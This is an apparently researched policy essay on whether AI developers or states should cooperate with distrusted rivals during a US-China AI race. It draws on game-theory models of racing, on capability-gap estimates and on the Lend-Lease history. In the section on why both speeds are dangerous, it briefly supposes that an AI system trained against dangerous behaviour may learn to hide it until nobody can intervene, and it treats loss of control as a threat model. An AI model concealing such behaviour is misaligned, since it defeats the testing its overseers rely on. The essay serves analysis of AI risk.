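# Cooperating with an untrustworthy AI developer or state during a race

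## What it means to cooperate with a rival whose values differ

In an AI race, companies or governments gain from developing more capable AI first, which tempts them to cut safety work to save time. In late 2026, the main race is between a few American companies and a larger number of Chinese ones, and both governments are watching closely. Rivals share some interests, since a system that escapes its developer's control could do harm far beyond the country that built it. They also have good reasons to doubt each other's aims and promises.

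A cautious developer or government that faces a capable rival it distrusts can work with that rival, compete with it, or try to hold it back. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a version of each option for states. In the cooperative scenario, governments build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development, and eventually halt it. In the competitive scenario, the US government races to establish unilateral control over AI worldwide. In the third, states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and progress stays slow. Barnett and Scher judge the risk of war to be low under a halt and high in the other two scenarios. They also think that building superhuman AI soon would, by default, lead to loss of human control, and a reader who doubts this will find competition less alarming than they do.

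In practice, actors mix these courses. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair of countries (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

### Three faults that people run together

People who call a rival dangerous may mean that it is value-divergent, incautious or untrustworthy. A value-divergent rival wants a substantially different outcome from advanced AI and would probably use a victory in ways the other side would regret. An incautious rival accepts more risk of disaster, whatever its aims. An untrustworthy rival is likely to break a promise once it would benefit from doing so.

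An actor can have any one of these faults without the others. A state laboratory whose only fault is divergent values might test every model for months and keep every agreement it signs, while its government plans to use advanced AI to make its own rule permanent. A start-up that is only incautious might have founders who want the same future as the cautious actor and always keep their word, but who would launch a model even though they put the chance of disaster at one in five. A company that is only untrustworthy might share the cautious actor's aims and test just as thoroughly, but sign a pledge not to train models above a certain size and then secretly train a larger one to win a contract.

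These cases need different remedies. A written agreement with the state laboratory is useful because the laboratory will keep it, but anything that makes the laboratory stronger is dangerous. The start-up's founders need better evidence of the danger and better safety methods, and their good intentions alone don't justify giving them a more powerful model. Appeals to common aims won't prevent the secret training run. To deal with that, the cautious actor needs either verification (checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence that a partner keeps an agreement) or terms that leave a partner worse off if it cheats.

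Real rivals usually attract suspicion on all three counts, though not equally, and evidence about one fault is poor evidence about another. For example, a government with repellent aims may be very careful about accidents. Officials in Beijing can also suspect Washington of the same three faults.

### Why both speeds are dangerous

A cautious actor's position is like a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill every runner. Unlike its incautious rivals, the cautious actor takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI systems will develop dangerous aims of their own. If it moves too fast, it may cause a catastrophe itself. If it stays out of the race, incautious actors will end up with the strongest systems, and it will have little means of stopping what follows. Testing does not conclusively show which systems are dangerous, because training that penalises dangerous behaviour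 may teach a system to hide it until nobody can intervene.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious developer has a six-month lead over an incautious rival. Launching today carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and each month of further testing lowers that by two percentage points. The rival will launch in six months with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, unless a safe system already exists that can contain the rival's. The cautious developer does best to test for almost the whole six months and launch at a risk of about 8 per cent. Testing for nine months would reduce its own risk to 2 per cent, but the rival would already have launched. If the rival could be relied on to wait three months longer, the cautious developer could use those months too, and the risk would fall to about 2 per cent. But if the cautious developer waits because of a promise that the rival then breaks,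 the risk is the rival's 30 per cent instead of about 8.

In the minefield picture, the hope is that cautious actors together have enough power at any given time to contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Containment would include monitoring for dangerous projects, securing models against theft, and using safe AI systems to find and repair weaknesses that a dangerous one could exploit.

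Every developer has an incentive to call itself cautious, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it is. A coalition chosen for caution alone could also well include a state whose victory its partners would regret, or a company that will leave as soon as it benefits from leaving.

### What each form of cooperation hands over

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that differ greatly in what the partner receives. Exchanging warnings gives the partner the least, as when one developer tells another that a certain kind of system broke out of its test environment, and how. Even this carries a risk, because news that a capability exists can encourage an incautious actor to pursue it.

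Under parallel restraint, each side limits itself and gives the other nothing, so the risk is that the other side will cheat. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trade gives the partner goods or money that it can use for other purposes. Sharing safety methods gives the partner knowledge that nobody can take back, and some of that knowledge also makes systems more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance.

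Sharing capability means handing over models, the techniques for training them, or the hardware to run them. A joint project shares the most, because partners who build a system together also gain access to each other's people and infrastructure. Rivals have undertaken joint projects when the costs were too high for one country, as with the International Space Station.

This order holds only for typical cases. A shipment of advanced chips is a kind of trade, but it effectively transfers capability. Parallel restraint can also be the most damaging item on the list if one side stops and the other secretly continues.

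Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration, a division that does not follow the ranking. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared viewpoints or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and they collaborate when they pursue shared goals jointly. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions about AI, counts as coordination. A joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes counts as collaboration. Warnings and parallel restraint are mostly coordination, and a joint project is mostly collaboration. Ordinary trade fits neither category very well, because a buyer and a seller need no common goal.

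They also name four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for deliberate harm, such as planting a hidden backdoor in shared software. They therefore judge verification research and writing common protocols to be more suitable for cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. The reasoning supports the ranking above, because a protocol mostly records what all parties already know, whereas computing infrastructure serves almost any purpose. Their assessment is qualitative, however, and compares risks without measuring the benefits that might justify them.

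### The race in late 2026

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens in China. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and xAI and Meta also build large models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* distinguishes China's technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is also a start-up.

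Companies and their governments do not always want the same thing. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported some kind of slowdown after AI systems behaved unpredictably in a series of incidents, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow. The US and Chinese governments do talk about AI, and held their first meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024.

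American and Chinese developers differ most in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power they use to train and run AI systems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese firms rent abroad. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much power as the United States but lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn it into useful computation.

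Chinese and American developers also differ in how they release their models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download, run and alter these "open-weight" models. The leading American developers keep the weights of their flagship models private and sell access. This difference matters for cooperation because a developer can't recall a model once others have copies, so a later promise of restraint covers only its future models. Open-weight models also spread quickly into the rival's own economy. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase all use Chinese models on locally hosted servers.

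Analysts usually express the front-runner's lead in capability over the next competitor as the number of months since the front-runner's models scored what the competitor's score now. On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

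Other comparisons yield smaller numbers, partly because they measure something else. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whatever their country of origin, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the gap between top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts it at around 3 per cent. A gap of 3 per cent and a gap of seven months can both be accurate, since a small difference in score may take a long time to close. Months are the more useful unit for an actor deciding whether it can risk slowing down.

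How a rival's models compare also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what a user sees. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it well behind the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 attempts at writing an exploit, it never gained full control of a target, while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average. These tests were few and preliminary, but they are better evidence about dangerous skills than a coding contest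 is. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also finds a substantial lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

Moonshot followed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the world's strongest open-weight model once the weights were out. Even so, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned at the end of November that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months.

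All these figures are based on released models, and American companies often hold back their strongest systems for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. ChinaTalk also examines how much China's position depends on following close behind. The think tank IFP estimates that the American advantage in compute alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence that they recover half is thin. If the estimate is roughly right, however, the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, and an American slowdown would shrink the lead by less than a simple count of months suggests.

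Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Without a clear answer, people can always object to an agreement by saying they need to get further ahead first.

Suppose the front-runner is six to nine months ahead of a rival whose aims it rejects, and the rival offers to exchange incident reports, to pause alongside it, or to buy its chips. Both would benefit this year. The front-runner has to ask when this short-term shared interest is worth acting on, and when acting on it would strengthen a future rival by giving the partner lasting power that it would otherwise have gained later or not at all. The answer may well differ between incident reports and chips, even with the same partner in the same month.

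## How a race changes what cooperation is worth

A deal with a rival is worth the difference between what happens with and without it. To estimate how rivals behave without a deal, researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The models below are small, and most of the numbers in them are invented. They show which features of a race make restraint worthwhile, but they cannot give the odds for the United States and China.

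### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

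In the model, a team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is thus a measure of value divergence. The model leaves out incaution and untrustworthiness, because all teams weigh disaster alike and none of them makes promises.

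Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They did this for three levels of knowledge about capability. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
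| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer here. Extra teams make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

One surprising result is that total ignorance about capabilities is the safest condition, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that information about capabilities can raise or lower risk. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the paper's model, public information is less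 risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Exchanging capability data could therefore make a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D, since it has to make up the whole lead by dropping precautions. If it undercuts by the smallest possible margin, it can expect a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. The follower does better by undercutting when

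s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.25, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.4. A deal that makes a rival's victory less bad therefore lowers the danger, but helping the rival catch up can raise it.

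How much time a cautious leader has for safety work depends on the follower's enmity, not the leader's. The leader can gain time if the follower expects the leader's victory to be less bad, for instance because the leader has credibly promised to share the benefits.

The value of an agreement can be calculated from the same numbers. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.25, racing gives the leader 0.4 and the follower 0.3. If both kept an agreement to be completely safe, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.75. But the follower could cheat by lowering its safety level to just under 0.9, which would let it win and get almost 0.9 instead of 0.75. With a lead of 0.2, the agreement adds less for both sides and the follower gains less by cheating. An agreement is therefore more valuable in a close race, but also more tempting to break. If the follower's enmity is 1,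 it gets nothing from the leader's safe victory and has no reason to sign.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. However, sharing technology can also shrink the lead, and under their formula the safety level then falls unless enmity drops by at least the same proportion. For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.4. If a joint programme halves both, the safety level stays at 0.4. If it halves the lead but lowers enmity only to 0.4, the safety level drops to 0.25.

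Nobody can put the American lead of six to nine months into this formula, because D measures a lead relative to what a team would gain by abandoning all its precautions, and nobody has measured that gain.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Much of the policy debate concerns a simpler choice between racing and holding back. People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the dilemma with nuclear weapons. Building an arsenal lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. Each country gets 0 if neither builds, 1 if it alone builds, −2 if only its rival builds, and −1 if both build. Both countries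 therefore build, and each gets −1 instead of 0.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other defects. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable once each side expects them.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found that an AI race can be either game. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that arrives first gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the shared danger. A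 country that holds back while its rival accelerates still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating, before it pays for the danger. If c is larger than this gain, the race is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, and a country's payoffs are as follows:

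| Its own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate | Hold back | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Hold back | Accelerate | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better against either choice. When c is 3, a country should copy whatever its rival does.

The cost c depends on what each side believes about the risk. If a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 20, a government that puts its probability at 5 per cent expects a cost of 1 and sees a prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts it at 15 per cent expects a cost of 3 and sees a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same belief, which they list as a limitation of the model. If only one government believes the probability is 15 per cent, its rival will accelerate regardless, and both will race because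 the worried government then gets a payoff of 3 by accelerating, instead of 1.

The table also shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it makes sense to do the same. The required confidence equals the gain from accelerating divided by c, which is about 67 per cent when c is 3 and 40 per cent when c is 5. When c is 1 the formula gives 200 per cent, so even a fully reliable promise would not be enough. Improving the loser's position also lowers the required confidence. If B rises from 2 to 6, the gain from accelerating falls to 1, and the required confidence when c is 3 falls to 33 per cent. Cooperating with a partner of doubtful honesty may therefore make sense when the danger is great or the loser's share is generous.

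### The argument about a race that may kill the winner

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers an agreement under which neither side builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of its AI and loses much more than W if it doesn't. Building alone is worse than pausing together once the chance of losing control exceeds W divided by the sum of W and the loss. That threshold would be 50 per cent if the loss were equal to W, 10 per cent if it were nine times W, and 1 per cent if it were 99 times W. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to pause if it expects the other to pause.

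How badly a side would fare under its rival's AI does not affect this threshold, but in the RAND model the loser's payoff matters a great deal. The results differ because the two analyses describe different agreements. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly reach AGI, so holding back means going more slowly and perhaps losing. In the essay, a pause means that nobody builds, so a side tempted to break it compares building with safety for everyone. Fear of defeat still matters in the essay's model because it raises the confidence a side needs before it will pause.

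Some opponents doubt that a pause could last. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind, so each side would fear a sudden dash by the other. That fear is enough to prevent cooperation even in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, so his objection is mainly about whether a dash could be detected in time.

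*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues on other grounds that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any unilateral pause makes the country less secure. That conclusion follows directly from the definition of security, which includes no cost for catastrophe. The paper justifies the definition on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. Governments may think this way, but that does not show that they are right.

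A race that may kill the winner is a stag hunt only for players who believe the risk is high enough. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly put that risk at 10 per cent or more, as the essay points out, but neither leads a state. According to the essay, it is less clear how to interpret Xi Jinping's mention of "loss of control" in a recent speech.

### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger potential catastrophe does not slow a race that has begun. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the player that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, and a catastrophe subtracts 100 from each player's. Deploying first is then worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth −20. Deploying is better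 by 7, and would be even if a catastrophe subtracted 1,000, because a player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys.

The comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. Tan explains that the analysis differs from the RAND report because Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race, while Tan's players treat their opponent's acceleration as the default. The table above shows the same cancellation, since a country whose rival accelerates gains 2 by accelerating too, whether c is 1 or 3. The size of the danger affects the decision only if the rival might hold back. Frightening both governments is therefore not enough to stop a race in progress, because each also needs evidence that the other will stop.

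A player that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's also has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If the rival's AI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the premium in this example is 10, which raises the advantage of deploying first from 7 to 17. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the most worried developer can have the strongest motive to hurry. Two developers can each believe that their own AI is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

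Sharing the prize works better than fear in this model. If the winner had to give the loser 45 per cent of the value, deploying first would yield only 0.8 more than waiting, which is less than the cost of deployment. But this creates a commitment problem, because a winner with a decisive advantage might refuse to share.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds a difference in strength between the two sides. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The model produces four situations. Both states race in "Preemption", and both pause in "Safe Harmony". In "Trust", both would pause if each could rely on the other, as in a stag hunt. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

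Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, is the outcome a cautious leader fears, and the formulas show how it arises. Suppose the leader in a winner-takes-all race has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides behave alike. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's chance rises from 12 to 38 per cent. If both sides consider a catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good, the leader does best to pause even if the follower races, and the follower does best to race. The follower will join the pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser of a safe race would keep 30 per cent of the prize, that threshold drops to about 2.2, so both sides pause.

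Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so the signatures are weak evidence of how much it would give up in a race.

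### Why a frustrated follower can be the most dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, found that a follower can become less dangerous as it catches up, the opposite of what the D/e result suggests. In its model, two players learn about a technology over time, and the follower may catch up by luck. In each period, a player can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win and also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both players.

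A follower tends to wait if it feels only moderate enmity towards its rival, or if its technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning. If it then catches up, it starts to compete, and the danger rises. A follower that dreads its rival's victory and has technology good enough to win will gamble on a version it barely understands. In one numerical example, deploying the newest version a player can build carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, while deploying an older one carries 1 per cent. A follower that gambles has to accept the 11 per cent risk, but once it catches up it can get the same performance from an older version at 1 per cent, so the race becomes safer.

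Helping a follower can raise or lower the danger, depending on its enmity and how good its current technology is. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders facing a desperate follower might make the world safer either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the follower gives up. They warn against treating this as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the lowest achievable risk of disaster. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a related bargain in which the leader shares discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology.

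Safety research can also make a race more dangerous. In one low-enmity example from Stafford and colleagues, both players avoid the most powerful versions of the technology when these carry a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent. If research lowers that risk below about 17 per cent, both deploy them at every stage of the race, and the overall chance of disaster can rise. Larger improvements reduce the danger, as do improvements to technology that rivals would use anyway. Rivals are more often set on using a technology when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to help between bitter rivals than between mild ones.

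Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These findings are from exploratory analyses, and each participant risked only their own payoff, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to competition than of how states would treat a shared catastrophe.

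### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a race as a single decision. Abraham and colleagues also examine a version in which countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI. Slower development can then bring benefits before AGI arrives, for example if it produces more useful products. When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if played once. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of ending without AGI, mutual restraint is stable as long as it gives each country at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 1. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant may therefore fail as AGI gets closer. Threats of retaliation help only if countries can detect cheating and have time to respond, and in a real race the balance of power may shift before they do.

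Real races also have many more than two players. The RAND report and Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single decision-maker, although several American companies and dozens of Chinese developers make their own decisions. Stafford and colleagues found similar results with three or more players, but a pact between two leaders can still fail if a third developer keeps racing. In the first table, the chance of disaster under total ignorance at an enmity of 1 rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 80 per cent with five.

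Partners that misreport their capabilities pose a further problem, because the D/e formula works only if the leader knows the true gap. Suppose the follower's enmity is 0.25 and the true lead is 0.1, but the follower hides some of its progress, so the leader believes the lead is 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The follower then wins with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it would get by losing. The chance of disaster is slightly over 30 per cent.

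A follower can also do damage by exaggerating its progress. If the true lead is 0.2 and the follower convinces the leader that it is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that an actor that overestimates a rival can put too much effort into capability and so increase the risk. A follower may want to look weak before it makes a dash and strong when it is bargaining for concessions, so a cautious leader has reason to doubt its reports of either weakness or strength.

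## When a common danger justifies helping an untrustworthy partner

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and by the end of the year Britain and the United States were supplying Joseph Stalin, a dictator who had signed a pact with Hitler in 1939. They helped him because they feared a German victory more than they feared him. Some people now argue that the United States and China should likewise help each other against dangers that threaten both, such as AI systems that escape human control, even though each would regret the other winning the AI race.

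The argument for a temporary alliance has four premises:

1. The common danger is worse than the partner.
2. The helper cannot meet the danger as well alone.
3. The help goes mainly to meeting the danger.
4. The partner's later gain in power costs the helper less than the danger averted.

### Weighing disaster against dominance

Help lowers the chance of the common disaster, but it also raises the chance that the partner later dominates the helper. It is worth giving when

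fall in chance of disaster × loss from disaster > rise in chance of dominance × loss from dominance.

In a hypothetical example, helping cuts the chance of a disaster from 20 to 12 per cent but raises the chance that the partner dominates from 10 to 18 per cent. The helper would lose 100 units in a disaster and 60 if the partner dominated. Helping therefore reduces the expected loss from disaster by 0.08 × 100, or 8, and raises the expected loss from domination by 0.08 × 60, or 4.8, leaving the helper 3.2 units better off.

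Helping becomes a mistake if the harm from the partner's dominance would exceed 100, or if help raises the chance of dominance by more than 13.3 percentage points, because 13.3 per cent of 60 is 8. The limit on harm is 100 because help lowers the chance of disaster by eight percentage points and raises the chance of dominance by the same amount, so it is worthwhile only if dominance is less harmful than disaster. If the two cannot both happen, the chance of avoiding both is 70 per cent with or without help.

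The decision to help depends as much on how the help changes the probabilities as on the size of the losses, so showing that the danger is worse than the partner is not enough to justify helping. It can make sense to help a partner that is worse than the danger if the help gives the partner almost no lasting power. If the partner's dominance would mean a loss of 150 but help makes it only two percentage points more likely, the expected loss is 3, well below the gain of 8.

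The helper also has to consider what else it could do with the same resources. If spending them on its own defences would cut the chance of disaster to 15 per cent, helping the partner instead would cut it by only three more percentage points. That extra gain of 3 is less than the 4.8 it would lose by helping.

Help can reduce the danger less than intended even if the partner uses every item as agreed, because it frees the partner's own resources for other purposes. Suppose this halves the effect on the danger in the original example, while the help still adds as much to the partner's power. The gain drops to 4, and the help is no longer worthwhile. Diversion matters least when the help has few other uses, as with locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

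Estimating the partner's later gain is harder, because it may appear only years after the common interest has ended. For instance, German-Soviet military cooperation in the 1920s helped rebuild an army that later invaded the Soviet Union. A helper can limit the damage by stopping when the danger fades, so it should weigh each round of help separately. Helping a partner early may be worth far more than helping the same partner later.

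### What Lend-Lease sent to the Soviet Union

The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 allowed President Franklin Roosevelt to supply any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. He extended it to the Soviet Union that autumn. *Economic warfare and the battlefield on the Eastern front, 1941-1945* (Harrison, 2024) puts American aid over the whole war at more than $10 billion and British aid at around £300 million. American goods included 15,000 aircraft, 427,000 vehicles, 2.8 million tons of steel, 4.5 million tons of food and 15 million pairs of army boots. The National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* also lists almost 2,000 locomotives and a Ford tyre factory.

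All this came to no more than 4 per cent of British and American war spending between mid-1942 and mid-1945, according to an earlier draft paper by Harrison (1993), *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945*. It mattered much more to the Soviet economy, as these figures from Harrison's 2024 paper show. They are in billions of roubles at 1937 prices, and the net imports came mainly from the Allies.

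| Year | Soviet GDP | Net imports | Imports as share of GDP | Defence spending | Civilian spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 218.7 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 61.8 | 157.2 |
| 1942 | 166.7 | 7.8 | 5% | 101.4 | 73.1 |
| 1943 | 185.4 | 19.0 | 10% | 113.2 | 91.2 |
| 1944 | 220.3 | 22.9 | 10% | 117.2 | 126.0 |

Harrison considers the small amount of aid the Soviet Union received in 1942 more important than the larger amounts that followed. That year the Red Army was retreating, civilians were freezing and starving, and the country could not replace its losses of people or equipment. With eight billion roubles less, the army would have retreated faster, or more civilians would have died, or more of the country's productive capital would have worn out. He thinks the war in the east would most likely have ended in 1943, presumably with a German victory. From 1943 the Soviet Union was winning by a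 wide margin, and he thinks a lack of aid then would have slowed its advance and perhaps led to stalemate.

Other historians believe the Soviet Union would have survived without help. David Glantz, a historian of the Eastern Front, credits the Soviet people and their commanders with the successes of 1941 and 1942, and estimates that victory without Lend-Lease might have taken 12 to 18 months longer. Harrison's case depends on how close the Soviet economy was to collapse in 1942. His figures suggest the danger was real, but they don't establish exactly where the breaking point was.

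Soviet leaders' own statements are of limited use for judging how much Allied aid mattered, because a partner has reason to exaggerate the value of help while it wants more and to play it down once it no longer does. Stalin reportedly said at the Tehran Conference in 1943 that his country would have lost without the machines it received, but he was speaking to the people who supplied them. After the war the chief Soviet planner, Nikolai Voznesensky, put Allied deliveries at only about 4 per cent of domestic industrial production, a figure Harrison calls misleading.

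### How much of the aid went to fighting Germany

Roosevelt was convinced that the western Allies could not do the Red Army's work themselves. According to Edele (2021), in *Better to lose Australia*, he said in March 1942 that "nothing could be worse" than a Russian collapse, and that he would rather lose Australia or New Zealand. Edele points out that until the western Allies could land large forces from the sea, only the Soviets could fight Hitler in continental Europe. The Red Army inflicted an estimated 70 per cent of the German army's battle deaths, according to the National WWII Museum.

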